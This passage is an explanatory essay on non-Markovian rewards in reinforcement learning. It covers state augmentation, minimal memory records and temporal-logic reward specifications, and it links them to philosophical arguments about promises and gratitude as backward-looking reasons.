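# Non-Markovian rewards and whether adding memory to the state accounts for promises and gratitude

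## What makes a reward or a moral reason depend on the past?

A non-Markovian reward depends on what has already happened, not only on the present situation and the action taken in it. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A robot might earn a point for bringing coffee, but only if somebody asked for it. Moral reasons can depend on the past in a similar way. Someone who promised to help a friend move house on Saturday has a reason to turn up, and that reason lies in the past promise. Gratitude for a favour works in much the same way. Some philosophers hold that reasons of this kind refute any theory on which rational action always aims at good results. Computer scientists have a standard technique for turning a reward that depends on the past into an ordinary one.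 How far the technique bears on the philosophers' claim is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the claim is.

### Markov decision processes

Most work in reinforcement learning models choice over time as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes an MDP as a loop. At each step, the agent, which learns and makes decisions, receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns the next state and a single number called the reward.

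The chapter's example is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. With a high charge, the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. With a low charge, it can also go home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. Suppose a search finds two cans on average, and a search on low charge has an even chance of draining the battery, in which case the robot brings home nothing. Searching on low charge then earns 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 on average. Recharging is better than searching because it earns 0 and always leaves the battery full.

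A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "search when high, recharge when low". The best policy has the highest expected total reward. This total is usually discounted, which means that each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a can collected now counts as 1, a can collected on the next step as 0.9, and a can collected ten steps from now as about 0.35.

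The calculation for the low battery used only the charge. How the battery became low doesn't affect what happens next, and neither does the number of cans the robot found yesterday. This is the Markov property. Once the current state and action are fixed, earlier states and actions don't affect the probabilities of the next state and reward. Sutton and Barto recommend thinking of this as a restriction on the state rather than on the decision process. The state has to include everything about the past that affects the future, so it may contain memories, and one of their examples is the state of having just been surprised.

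The same chapter proposes the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising an expected sum of such numbers. It also asks readers, as an exercise, to find clear exceptions to the MDP framework, and promises and gratitude are natural candidates.

### Coffee that somebody asked for

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) pointed out in *Rewarding Behaviors* that designers often want to reward behaviour that extends over time, and that the Markov assumption fits such rewards badly. Coffee delivery has since become the standard example. Gaon and Brafman (2020) use a version in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* in which a robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone requested it earlier and has not yet received it.

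Suppose the robot's state records only whether anybody is asking for coffee right now and whether the robot is handing over a cup right now. On Monday morning, Ana asked for coffee five minutes ago and is still waiting. On Tuesday morning, nobody has asked. The robot is standing idle in the kitchen both times, and its state is the same. Bringing coffee should earn 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday, but a reward function that reads only the state and the action must give the same reward on both mornings, so it will be wrong on at least one of them.

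Gaon and Brafman observe that an agent that learns in this setting without considering the past ends up either always making coffee or never making it, depending on how often people ask and how much trouble it is to make. Suppose, for illustration, that an order is outstanding on three mornings in ten, filling it earns a reward of 1, and making coffee carries a penalty of 0.2. Making coffee every morning yields an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.1, which is better than doing nothing, so the robot makes it every day, even though nobody wants it on seven days in ten. If the penalty rises to 0.4, the average falls to −0.1, and the robot never makes coffee, even when Ana has asked for it. A robot that remembered orders would make coffee only on mornings when one was outstanding, and would average 0.24 with the lower penalty and 0.18 with the higher one.

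Many other everyday objectives depend on the past. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, mention a robot that should close doors after opening them and enter restricted areas only after getting permission. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, imagine a care robot that must ensure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours, with a penalty if the patient takes a second one too soon. They also mention goals that earn a reward only the first time they are achieved.

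The formal change is small. In an ordinary MDP the reward function takes a state and an action and returns a number:

R : S × A → ℝ

In a non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP, it takes the whole history, meaning the sequence of states and actions up to now:

R : (S × A)* → ℝ

The star stands for finite sequences of any length. The dynamics stay Markovian, since the coffee machine works the same way whether or not anyone placed an order. The reward at step i now depends on the first i steps together, but it is still discounted by a factor of γ to the power i − 1. The policy, however, may now need to base its actions on the history.

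Whether a reward is non-Markovian depends on what the state contains. If the robot's state includes one extra variable, "order received and not yet served", the coffee reward becomes Markovian. Adding information about the past to the state for this purpose is called state augmentation. Gaon and Brafman say that it is always possible except in pathological cases. Thiébaux and colleagues define when the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original, and a best policy for an equivalent problem also gives a best policy for the original.

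In the coffee and pill examples, the past event is a guide to something that is true now. The last pill matters because some of the drug is still in the patient's body, and Ana's request matters, at least in part, because she presumably still wants coffee. A robot with good enough sensors might detect these present facts without any memory. It is less obvious that a promise or a favour matters only because of its remaining effects.

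### Reasons that lie in the past

Much of the philosophical discussion goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, whose *Intention* (1957) defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks 2004) lists several kinds of answer she accepts. The agent may mention something in the future ("to catch the train"), offer an interpretation of the action ("out of friendship"), or mention something in the past that matters because the agent thinks of it as good or bad.

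Anscombe's example of an answer from past history is revenge: "I killed him because he killed my brother". She calls this a backward-looking motive and distinguishes it from a mental cause, such as being startled. Someone who says they knocked a cup off the table because a noise startled them is also citing an earlier event, but on her account only backward-looking motives must involve the notions of good and harm. The avenger sees the brother's death as a harm and means to do harm in return, whereas a person can jump at a noise without thinking it good or bad. She admits that the line between cause and reason is sometimes blurred, as in "I put it down because he told me to". A robot bringing coffee because someone ordered it is rather closer to that case than to revenge.

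A backward-looking reason is a reason for acting that consists in a past fact. Promises are the other standard case. In *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, Nieswandt describes promising as giving a sign that creates a duty for oneself. The sign may be the words "I promise", a signature, or a nod at the right moment. The sign means that giving it creates this duty. So someone who has to justify keeping a promise can simply cite the promise.

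The philosopher Roger Teichmann uses these observations to argue against the expected-utility model of rational choice, which is standard in economics and decision theory. In that model, a rational agent weighs the value of each possible result of an act by its probability and chooses the act with the highest total. In *Rational Choice Theory and Backward-Looking Motives* (2018), Teichmann argues that the model fails for gratitude, fidelity and many forms of honesty. A later chapter with the same title (2022) illustrates the argument with someone who is sending flowers to Emily. Asked why, the sender replies, "Because she drove me to hospital when I broke my arm."

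In the model Teichmann describes, a reason for doing something is either that doing it is one's end or that it is a means to one's end, and an end is a state of affairs that one could still bring about. The drive to hospital is not an end in this sense, because it has already happened and sending flowers cannot bring it about or make it more likely. A defender of the model therefore has to look for an aim behind the sender's answer, perhaps pleasing Emily or maintaining the friendship, and deny that the answer as given was the real reason.

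An example from Teichmann's *The Importance of the Past* (2013) helps to test these redescriptions. A sender has noticed that people enjoy gifts more when they have earlier done the giver a service, and sends Emily flowers for that reason. This sender treats the trip to hospital only as evidence of how much Emily will enjoy the flowers. On learning that Emily enjoys all gifts equally and that a neighbour enjoys them more, the sender would lose the reason to give them to Emily, whereas a grateful sender would not switch to the neighbour.

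Decision theorists have a less psychological option, which is to price the flowers. They can ask for the smallest sum of money the sender would accept in place of Emily's receiving them, and treat that sum as the value of the outcome, or treat the value as infinite if no sum would do. Teichmann replies that this doesn't change the original reason. If the sender would take £60 to forget about the flowers, then a forward-looking reason, getting £60, can outweigh gratitude. The price measures how strong the sender's reason is, but it doesn't show that the reason was an aim.

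The sender does have an aim, which is that Emily should get the flowers, and would not hand them to a courier known to throw parcels away. This fits Anscombe's test for acting with a further intention, by which a person who does one thing so that another will happen cannot also accept that the second won't happen. Teichmann's argument is compatible with the sender having this aim. It requires only that when someone asks why Emily should have flowers, the honest answer is again the drive to hospital.

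It is also not quite clear that the past is what matters. People say "thanks so much for coming with me to the police station" before they have set off. Teichmann finds this case tricky, because the gratitude remains even if something then prevents the friend from coming, and he relies instead on the many kinds of gratitude that evidently do concern past acts. Anselm Müller, whose view he discusses, goes further. Müller thinks a backward-looking reason is essentially a fact that prompts the agent because it seems to call for a response, rather than a good that attracts the agent and seems to need bringing about. The fact need not be a past one, and Müller counts some reasons for voting as related. Teichmann agrees that they are related but keeps to past facts, because a voter wants a certain party in power in the future.

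### Two forms of the worry

One could take Teichmann's complaint in two ways, and different evidence bears on each. In its expressive form, the complaint is that no score of present states can give the right verdicts about what to do. Emily should get flowers, and a neighbour who did nothing should not. If the two cases differ only in what happened last month, a score based only on the present will be the same for both, just as the coffee robot's reward was the same on Monday and Tuesday. One can test this claim with mathematics and engineering, by finding either a state and a reward function that give the right verdict in every case, or two cases that share a state but call for different acts.

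In its explanatory form, the objection is that even a score with the right verdicts leaves out why the situation calls for the act. Suppose a designer adds the entry "Emily drove me to hospital and I have not thanked her" to the state, and awards one point for sending flowers while the entry stands. The flowers now go to Emily rather than the neighbour, but the table of rewards does not explain why sending them should be worth a point. Teichmann's reply about the price of the flowers is an objection of this kind, because he grants the decision theorist a number and objects that it does not replace the reason. His broader claim, that attempts to describe grateful or faithful action in the terms of rational choice theory fail, could cover both forms of the objection.

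A defender of the enlarged state can reply that a reward function is meant only to rank ways of acting, not to explain anything. The defender can also reply that the new entry in the state is the past fact that the grateful person cites, so the enlarged state omits nothing. More examples of correct or incorrect verdicts will not settle this disagreement, since the two sides may agree about every one. Moral philosophers have a version of the same dispute over consequentializing, which means restating a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes that yields the same verdicts on acts.

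## How does adding memory to the state make a reward Markovian?

The coffee robot could tell Monday from Tuesday once its state included the variable "order received and not yet served". The same method works for any reward that a designer can write as a function of the history, although Bacchus and colleagues observed that the enlarged states are often hard to design by hand. Showing that the enlarged problem is equivalent to the original requires a definition of equivalence and a short proof.

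### When the two problems are equivalent

In the definition that Thiébaux and colleagues use, an NMRDP consists of a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set A(s) of actions available in each state s, the probability Pr(s, a, t) that action a leads from state s to state t, and a reward function R. Their histories are sequences of states only, without the actions, so

R : S* → ℝ

If the process has passed through the states s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ, the agent receives R(s₀, …, sᵢ) at step i. The value of a policy π is

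V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₀, s₁) + γ²R(s₀, s₁, s₂) + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen when the agent follows π. Most methods for solving MDPs work out how much each state is worth, so they don't apply directly when that depends on the history.

An augmented state is an ordinary state together with a record of the past. A prime marks anything that belongs to the MDP with augmented states, and τ is the function that strips off the record and returns the ordinary state. The MDP is equivalent to the NMRDP if four conditions hold:

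1. The initial augmented state is a version of the initial state: τ(s₀′) = s₀.
2. The record doesn't change which actions are available: A′(s′) = A(τ(s′)).
3. If some action can lead from s to t, then each augmented version s′ of s has exactly one successor t′ that is a version of t and satisfies Pr′(s′, a, t′) = Pr(s, a, t) for every action a.
4. If s₀′, …, sᵢ′ is a possible sequence of augmented states and stripping off the records gives the possible sequence s₀, …, sᵢ, then R′(sᵢ′) = R(s₀, …, sᵢ).

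Under condition 3, the record changes in a fixed way as the ordinary state changes, and it has no effect on the world, so the coffee machine breaks down just as often whether or not the robot remembers an order. Condition 4 makes the reward Markovian because its left-hand side depends on a single augmented state, even though its right-hand side depends on the whole history.

### Why a policy keeps its value

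Let π′ be any policy that assigns an action to each augmented state. We want to turn it into a policy π for the original NMRDP and show that the two have the same value.

The history that contains only s₀ matches s₀′, by condition 1. Suppose the history so far matches a sequence ending in sᵢ′, and the next ordinary state is t. Condition 3 provides one augmented version of t to go to next. The process can't go to a different version of t, because the probabilities of the successors that condition 3 provides already add up to 1, so every other state has probability 0. Each possible history therefore matches exactly one sequence of augmented states.

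To translate π′, the agent finds the augmented state sᵢ′ that matches the history s₀, …, sᵢ and takes the action π′ prescribes there. Condition 2 guarantees that this action is available. The agent doesn't have to go back over the history each time, since it can update the record as it goes.

The probabilities also match. The chance of a particular history is the product of the chances of its individual steps. At every step the two policies choose the same action, and by condition 3 that action has the same chance of leading to the matching next state. By condition 4 the rewards along matching sequences are equal as well, and each carries the same power of γ. The expected total over the first n steps is therefore the same for both policies, whatever n is, and so is the total over an unlimited number of steps:

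V(π) = V′(π′)

No policy for the NMRDP can do better by using details of the history that the record leaves out. Any such policy has a counterpart in the augmented MDP with the same value, although the counterpart may depend on the whole sequence of augmented states. This dependence gives no advantage because, as Brafman and colleagues note, an infinite-horizon MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Translating that policy back gives an optimal policy for the NMRDP.

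### A reward that comes only once

Thiébaux and colleagues illustrate the definition with a two-state process in which a proposition p is false in s₀ and true in s₁. In s₀, action a leads to s₁ with probability 0.1, and action b does so with probability 0.5. If the action fails, the agent stays in s₀. In s₁, the agent can stay (action c) or return to s₀ (action d), and both actions always succeed. The agent earns a reward only the first time p is true. Suppose the reward is 1 and γ is 0.9.

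No reward on the two ordinary states can express this. If s₁ always pays 1, the agent does best to go there and stay, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the moment it arrives. If s₁ pays nothing, the agent has no reason to go there at all. One added bit, recording whether p has been true at any earlier step, solves the problem:

| Augmented state | p now | p earlier | Reward | Where the actions lead |
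|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀′ | false | no | 0 | a: s₁′ with probability 0.1, otherwise s₀′; b: s₁′ or s₀′, 0.5 each |
| s₁′ | true | no | 1 | c: s₃′; d: s₂′ |
| s₂′ | false | yes | 0 | a: s₃′ with probability 0.1, otherwise s₂′; b: s₃′ or s₂′, 0.5 each |
| s₃′ | true | yes | 0 | c: s₃′; d: s₂′ |

Both s₁′ and s₃′ are versions of s₁, but only s₁′ gives a reward. The agent can never return to s₁′ after leaving it, because the bit never changes back to "no".

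An ordinary MDP calculation now finds the best policy. Let V be the value of s₀′ if the agent keeps choosing b. On the next step, the agent is equally likely to collect the reward of 1 or return to s₀′, so V = 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × V), which gives V ≈ 0.82. The same calculation for a gives about 0.47. The agent should therefore choose b until p is true, after which its choices make no difference.

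For example, one policy chooses b in s₀′, d in s₁′, a in s₂′ and c in s₃′. In the original process, this policy chooses b in s₀ if p has never been true and a if it has. The history s₀, s₀, s₁, s₀ matches s₀′, s₀′, s₁′, s₂′, so the agent's next action is a. In both processes, this history has probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 and includes a single reward of 1, which arrives at step 2 and is discounted to 0.81.

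### Using the whole history as the state

A suitable record always exists, because the record can be the entire history. Each possible history becomes an augmented state, and τ maps it to its last state. An action that leads from s to t in the original process leads, with the same probability, from a history ending in s to that history with t added. The reward for an augmented state is whatever R assigns to that history. All four conditions hold almost by definition, and a policy for the augmented MDP is a policy that depends on the history.

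Adding memory to the state works for any function of the history. A reward for breaking only the promises an agent made on Tuesdays would become Markovian in the same way. The construction therefore doesn't restrict what the reward function contains or help a designer choose one.

Keeping the whole history in the state is also very wasteful. In the example with p, either state can follow either state, so there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and more than a million after twenty. The agent never returns to the same augmented state within a run. Economists face the same problem when people's preferences depend on past consumption. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, notes that the relevant state may then be the whole history even if the physical world is Markovian, and the state grows with the length of the planning period.

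### The smallest record that is enough

Most of the history usually makes no difference to later rewards. Once p has been true, it doesn't matter whether that happened on step 3 or step 300. Thiébaux and colleagues make this precise by treating two histories h and k as interchangeable if they end in the same ordinary state and

R(h followed by Δ) = R(k followed by Δ)

for every sequence of states Δ that could come next, including the empty sequence. Interchangeable histories then share one augmented state. They don't have to be the same length, since the discounting depends on the step and not on R.

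Merging interchangeable histories into single states still gives an MDP. Interchangeable histories earn the same reward now, since the empty sequence is one of the continuations. They end in the same ordinary state, so they have the same available actions and transition probabilities. They also stay interchangeable if both continue with the same state t, because anything that could follow t was already part of a continuation of the original histories, where the rewards were equal. An agent that knows only which group its history belongs to can therefore work out the next group from the next state.

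No equivalent MDP can have fewer states. Suppose an equivalent MDP put two histories into the same augmented state, even though some continuation Δ earned a reward of 1 after the first history and 0 after the second. Δ would then lead from that shared state to the same augmented state in both cases. Condition 4 would require the reward of that final state to be both 1 and 0, but a state has only one reward.

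One way to find the groups is to start with too few and split them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Minimal Markovization via Stable Quotients in Holonomy-Cover Decision Processes* for processes in which the visible state is Markovian but the reward also depends on a hidden mode, which each visible move changes in a fixed way. Their procedure first separates modes that give different immediate rewards for some action. It then separates any two modes that the same move takes into different groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. In one test, it reduced 216 states to 25 without changing any reward, transition or best achievable value.

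The same kind of splitting shows that all four states in the table for p are necessary. The states s₁′ and s₃′ have different rewards, so they separate immediately. At first s₀′ and s₂′ stay together, because both have reward 0. But moving from s₀ to s₁ takes the agent from s₀′ to s₁′ and from s₂′ to s₃′. Since s₁′ and s₃′ are already separate, s₀′ and s₂′ must separate too. Haskell obtains a smallest record in a similar way for preferences that needn't be a discounted sum of rewards, by merging histories if the decision maker is indifferent between them under every plan that could follow them both.

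Considering only continuations that can actually happen can save memory. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with two propositions, p and q, in which the agent earns a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier. In their process, if p becomes true while q is false, no action has any further effect and q can never become true. The agent will get no more rewards, so it doesn't need to remember how long p has been true. A program that builds the augmented states as it goes, without looking ahead, may still store this unnecessary distinction.

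*Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1997) distinguishes two requirements for a record that a designer chooses by hand. The record must be sufficient, meaning that it and the current state together determine the reward. It must also be dynamically closed, meaning that its present value and the state determine its next value. A designer can easily meet the first requirement and forget the second. Suppose a robot earns a reward for delivering coffee exactly two steps after an order. The bit "there was an order two steps ago" is sufficient, but the robot can't update it without a second bit, "there was an order one step ago". Translations from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, can automatically produce records that meet both requirements.

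The same paper points out that equivalence preserves the value of every policy, including bad ones, which is more than most designers need. If an agent earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order, the record has to include the time of the order. But bad weather may make any delivery too risky to attempt. The best policy then doesn't attempt one, so a method that looks only for the best policy can ignore the time of the order in those states.

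### A promise over two days

Suppose that on day 1 an agent either promises to help a friend the next day or stays silent. On day 2 it is at home in both cases and can help or rest. The reward is 1 for helping and 3 for resting, but resting after a promise reduces the reward by 5.

| Day 1 | Help on day 2 | Rest on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Stayed silent | 1 | 3 |

So the agent should help if it promised and rest if it didn't. Suppose the day-2 state is only "at home", and let x be the reward for helping there and y the reward for resting. Making the agent help after a promise requires x to be greater than y, and making it rest after silence requires y to be greater than x, so no choice of x and y produces both behaviours. Changing the day-1 rewards doesn't solve this, because the agent's day-1 reward is the same whether it then helps or rests. *Detecting Hidden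 Triggers*, a 2024 paper on learning history-dependent rewards, cites the general result that for some state representations, there are behaviours that no Markovian reward can encode.

Now add one bit to the state, which records whether the agent promised. Promising on day 1 leads to "at home, promised", where helping pays 1 and resting pays −2. Staying silent leads to "at home, not promised", where helping pays 1 and resting pays 3. A reward function that reads only the current augmented state and action now gives the right verdict in both cases. (It also gives the agent an incentive not to promise at all, since silence leads to 3 and a promise to 1 at best.)

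This example needs a slightly different definition of equivalence. Promising changes the agent's action but not the ordinary states it passes through, so a history of states alone would omit the promise. Brafman and colleagues include actions in the history and require a unique next augmented state for each action separately. With that change, promising and staying silent can lead to different versions of "at home", and the proof still holds.

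One bit is also the minimum. The two histories that reach day 2 earn different rewards, −2 and 3, if the agent then rests, so they need different augmented states. The record can omit whether the agent made the promise in writing or over the phone, as long as the reward function treats these promises alike. A designer who wanted a written promise to count more would need a larger record.

The expressive form of the objection from promises is therefore correct if the state is "at home", but not if it is "at home, promised". This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers, but they must be supplied separately. The theorem assumes a penalty of 5 for resting after a promise, and shows only that a reward on augmented states can reproduce that judgement.

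### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the dynamics are Markovian. This might fail in the promise example if the friend is more likely to phone on the morning of day 2 after hearing a promise. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers this more general case, where the next observation, like the reward, depends on the whole history. Augmentation can often still work. The 1997 paper by Bacchus and colleagues allows both rewards and the effects of actions to depend on the past, and handles both by adding variables that track the relevant events. The record then has to determine the probability of a phone call as well as the reward for helping.

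The theorem also assumes that the agent can observe its state, including the record. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) studies regular decision processes, in which the history determines the record's value but the agent sees only the history. If the agent knows the rule for updating the record, it can compute that value. Otherwise it has to learn the rule from experience.

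Even an agent that knows the rule may not know the record's starting value. For example, a household robot that comes back from repair on day 2 might not be able to tell whether it made a promise the day before. Zhang and colleagues show that in their setting the state must then include a probability for each possible value of the record. If the robot thinks the probability that it promised is q, helping is worth 1 and resting is worth 3 − 5q on average, so it should help if q is greater than 0.4. If q is lower, it will rest and sometimes break a promise.

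Finally, the record has to follow events correctly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses reward machines, which are finite-state machines that keep track of the past events relevant to a reward. It notes that adding a "perfect" reward-machine state to what the agent observes makes the environment Markovian. A state with errors may not. A record of promises depends on something that sorts what people say and do into events such as "promise made", and it might miss a promise made with a nod.

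Suppose the agent promises half the time and the record misses one promise in ten, but never registers a promise that the agent didn't make. When the bit reads "not promised", the probability that the agent did promise is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. This is well below 0.4, so resting is the better choice even for an agent that knows about the fault. It will break one promise in ten, and each time it will receive −2 in a state where the table lists 3.

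## How is a rule about the past written in temporal logic?

One bit of memory was enough for a promise over two days, but longer rules need a more systematic method. In 1996, Bacchus and colleagues proposed that designers write the behaviour they want to reward as a formula of temporal logic and attach a number to it. A program then works out what the agent must remember and builds the equivalent MDP.

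### "Previously" and "since"

Their language is past linear temporal logic, or PLTL. It starts from propositions that are true or false at each step, such as "coffee" or "promised", and joins them with ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and ∨ (or). It then adds two operators, ⊖ for "previously" and S for "since". A formula without these operators is true or false of a single state, whereas a PLTL formula is true or false of a history s₀, …, sᵢ:

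- A proposition p is true of the history if it is true in the last state, sᵢ.
- ¬f is true if f is false, and f ∧ g is true if f and g are both true.
- ⊖f is true if i > 0 and f is true of the shorter history s₀, …, sᵢ₋₁.
- f S g is true if g was true at some step j, with j ≤ i, and f has been true at every step after j, up to and including i.

So "closed S alarm" means that the alarm rang at some point and the door has been closed ever since. The door may have been open when the alarm rang, because f only has to be true after step j. On the first step, ⊖f is false for every f because there is no earlier step.

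"Once f" stands for true S f, which means f is true now or was true at some earlier step. "Onceₖ f" means f was true in at least one of the previous k steps.

A reward function is a list of pairs (f : r), where f is a formula and r is a number. At every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the history so far. Thiébaux and colleagues give an example with a coin that starts on tails. The pair (heads ∧ ¬⊖once heads : 5) rewards the first head, and (⊖⊖heads ∧ ⊖heads ∧ ¬heads : 1) rewards each sequence of heads, heads, tails. If the coin shows tails, heads, heads, tails, the rewards are 0, 5, 0 and 1.

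A few patterns cover many everyday rules. The formulas below adapt the list in *Representing Rewards with PLTL* (Thiébaux 2006) to the coffee robot.

| What earns the reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Any coffee | coffee |
| The first coffee ever | coffee ∧ ¬⊖once coffee |
| Every coffee after the first request | coffee ∧ once request |
| Only the first coffee after each request | coffee ∧ ⊖(¬coffee S request) |
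| Any coffee within k steps of a request | coffee ∧ onceₖ request |
| Coffee at most once every k steps | coffee ∧ ¬onceₖ coffee |

Small differences between these formulas can greatly change how a reward-maximising agent behaves. Under the third, the robot earns a reward for every cup it makes after a single request from Ana. The fifth has a milder version of the same fault. If Ana asks at step 2 and k is 3, cups at steps 3, 4 and 5 all earn the reward. A designer who wants one prompt cup per request has to combine the fourth and fifth formulas.

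### A promise as a formula

A promise is outstanding if the agent made it and has neither helped nor been released from it since:

outstanding = (¬helped ∧ ¬released) S promised

It is broken if it is still outstanding at the deadline:

broken = deadline ∧ outstanding

The pair (broken : −5) then gives the penalty from the two-day example. Brafman and colleagues cover actions such as promising by adding one proposition for each action, which is true at the step where the agent takes that action.

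Writing the rule down exposes choices that the English word "broken" leaves open. Suppose "deadline" is true every Saturday. A promise that the agent misses on the first Saturday stays outstanding, so the agent loses another 5 on each later Saturday until it helps or the friend releases it. That may be what the designer wants, since it gives the agent a reason to help late. If the designer wants a single penalty, the first deadline has to end the matter:

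deadline ∧ ¬helped ∧ ¬released ∧ ⊖((¬helped ∧ ¬released ∧ ¬deadline) S promised)

PLTL can state either rule exactly, but it gives no guidance on which one is right about promises.

Some people would object to weighing a broken promise against rewards at all. The same kind of formula can also forbid actions. *Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) uses past formulas to remove actions from the agent's options based on its history. A designer could use "outstanding" to remove "rest" on the day of the move, so that the agent could not rest however large the reward for resting.

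### Why one bit is enough

Checking whether a promise is outstanding might seem to require a search through the whole history. An equivalence makes the search unnecessary:

f S g ≡ g ∨ (f ∧ ⊖(f S g))

"f since g" is true now if g is true now, or if f is true now and "f since g" was already true one step ago. For the promise, this becomes

outstanding now = promised now ∨ (¬helped now ∧ ¬released now ∧ outstanding one step ago)

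Everything on the right-hand side is in the present state except the last item, and one stored bit can hold that. Here is how it works over a week in which an agent promises to help on Saturday, is let off, and promises again:

| Day | What happens | Outstanding the day before? | Outstanding now? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | nothing | no | no | 0 |
| Tuesday | agent promises | no | yes | 0 |
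| Wednesday | nothing | yes | yes | 0 |
| Thursday | friend releases agent | yes | no | 0 |
| Friday | agent promises again | no | yes | 0 |
| Saturday | deadline, agent rests | yes | yes | −5 |

By Saturday the agent has no record of when it promised, or of the earlier promise and release, but the rule doesn't depend on either. The bit also can't record how many promises are outstanding. If the agent had promised on both Tuesday and Friday to help with two separate jobs, one act of help would cancel both promises. Promises to different people, or about different jobs, need separate propositions and bits.

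### Three ways to build the augmented states

Regression extends this trick to every PLTL formula. The regression of f through a state s, written Reg(f, s), is the formula that must have been true one step earlier for f to be true now, given that the present state is s. The rules are short:

- Reg(p, s) is "true" if p is true in s, and "false" otherwise.
- Reg(¬f, s) = ¬Reg(f, s), and Reg(f ∧ g, s) = Reg(f, s) ∧ Reg(g, s).
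- Reg(⊖f, s) = f.
- Reg(f S g, s) = Reg(g, s) ∨ (Reg(f, s) ∧ (f S g)).

If the agent promises in s, regressing "outstanding" gives "true", so the past makes no difference. If it helps and makes no new promise, the result is "false". If it does neither, the result is "outstanding" itself, meaning that the promise is outstanding now if and only if it was outstanding yesterday. Regression takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

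Thiébaux and colleagues compare three translations that use this idea, two from Bacchus and colleagues' 1996 paper and one from their 1997 paper. The simplest, PLTLSIM, labels each augmented state with every part of the reward formula that is true of the history so far. For the reward formula q ∧ ⊖⊖p, the parts are p, q, ⊖p, ⊖⊖p and the whole formula. To label the next augmented state, the program regresses each part through the next ordinary state and checks whether the current label makes the result true. The labels always determine the reward, but they often contain more than the agent needs. In the earlier example where the agent can reach a dead end and never make q true, PLTLSIM keeps recording how long ago p was true.

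PLTLMIN avoids this by first preparing a list of formulas for each ordinary state. At the start, each list contains only the reward formulas. For each possible next state, PLTLMIN regresses every formula on that state's list through that state and adds the results to the present state's list. It repeats this until no list changes. The labels then use only formulas from these lists. In the dead end, the list contains only the reward formula, so the agent stops tracking p. The preparation can be very slow, though. In the worst case, the number of passes and the space required are exponential in the length of the formulas.

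PLTLSTR, the 1997 method, never lists the states at all. It suits problems where a state is a combination of variables and a tree or diagram describes how each action changes each variable. The program adds a few true-or-false variables for the past and describes their changes in the same way. Bacchus and colleagues put ⊖ in front of each of these formulas, so that the agent can work out its new value from the previous step alone. For the promise, the one new variable is "outstanding one step ago". A more tangled formula, once (p S (q ∨ ⊖r)), needs three:

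- t₁ = ⊖once (p S (q ∨ ⊖r))
- t₂ = ⊖(p S (q ∨ ⊖r))
- t₃ = ⊖r

The formula is true now exactly when q ∨ t₃ ∨ (p ∧ t₂) ∨ t₁ is true. The method never adds more variables than there are temporal operators in the formulas. It adds all of them to every state, even where they are irrelevant, and relies on the MDP solver to ignore the ones that make no difference to a good policy.

### Writing the rule forwards

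Thiébaux and colleagues also developed an alternative that looks forwards. Their language, $FLTL, has the operators ○ ("next"), □ ("always from now on") and U ("until"), and a special symbol $, which means that the agent receives the reward now. Their "until" is weak, so f U g doesn't require g ever to happen. The rule that only the first coffee earns a reward becomes

¬coffee U (coffee ∧ $)

The program updates the formula one state at a time as it moves through the history, a process called progression. At each step it checks whether the formula could still be true if the agent received no reward now. Before the coffee arrives, it could, so the agent gets no reward and the formula carries over unchanged. When the coffee arrives, withholding the reward would make the formula false, so the agent receives it. That satisfies the formula, leaving nothing to track. An augmented state consists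 of an ordinary state and what remains of the formula.

This gives the smallest record that a program can find without looking ahead, which Thiébaux and colleagues call blind minimality. The language also allows some strange rules, such as ○p → $, which gives a reward now if p will be true on the next step. The agent can't know that yet, so Thiébaux and colleagues restrict the method to formulas that don't make rewards depend on the future in this way. PLTL doesn't need the restriction because its formulas can't refer to the future.

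They suggest that some rules are more natural in one direction than the other. Giving children a strawberry dessert because they have been good all day fits the past-oriented language. Promising them a movie if they tidy their room, and the idea of promising in general, fits $FLTL better. (In this example the promise comes from the person who hands out the rewards, not from the agent who earns them.)

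An agent's own promise can go either way. With −5 attached, the following formula gives the same single penalty as the longer PLTL formula above:

□(promised → ○((¬helped ∧ ¬released ∧ ¬deadline) U (helped ∨ released ∨ (deadline ∧ $))))

After a promise, the program has to keep the part that begins with "¬helped". It drops that part when the agent helps, the friend releases the agent or the deadline passes, so this version also needs only one bit. In PLTL, the bit records that the agent promised and that nothing has cancelled the promise since. In $FLTL, it records that a penalty will follow if the deadline comes before help or release. The two agents have the same states, rewards and best policies. Because the same bit fits both descriptions, it is hard to tell from how the agent stores a promise whether the reason for keeping it lies in the past.

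### How the methods compare

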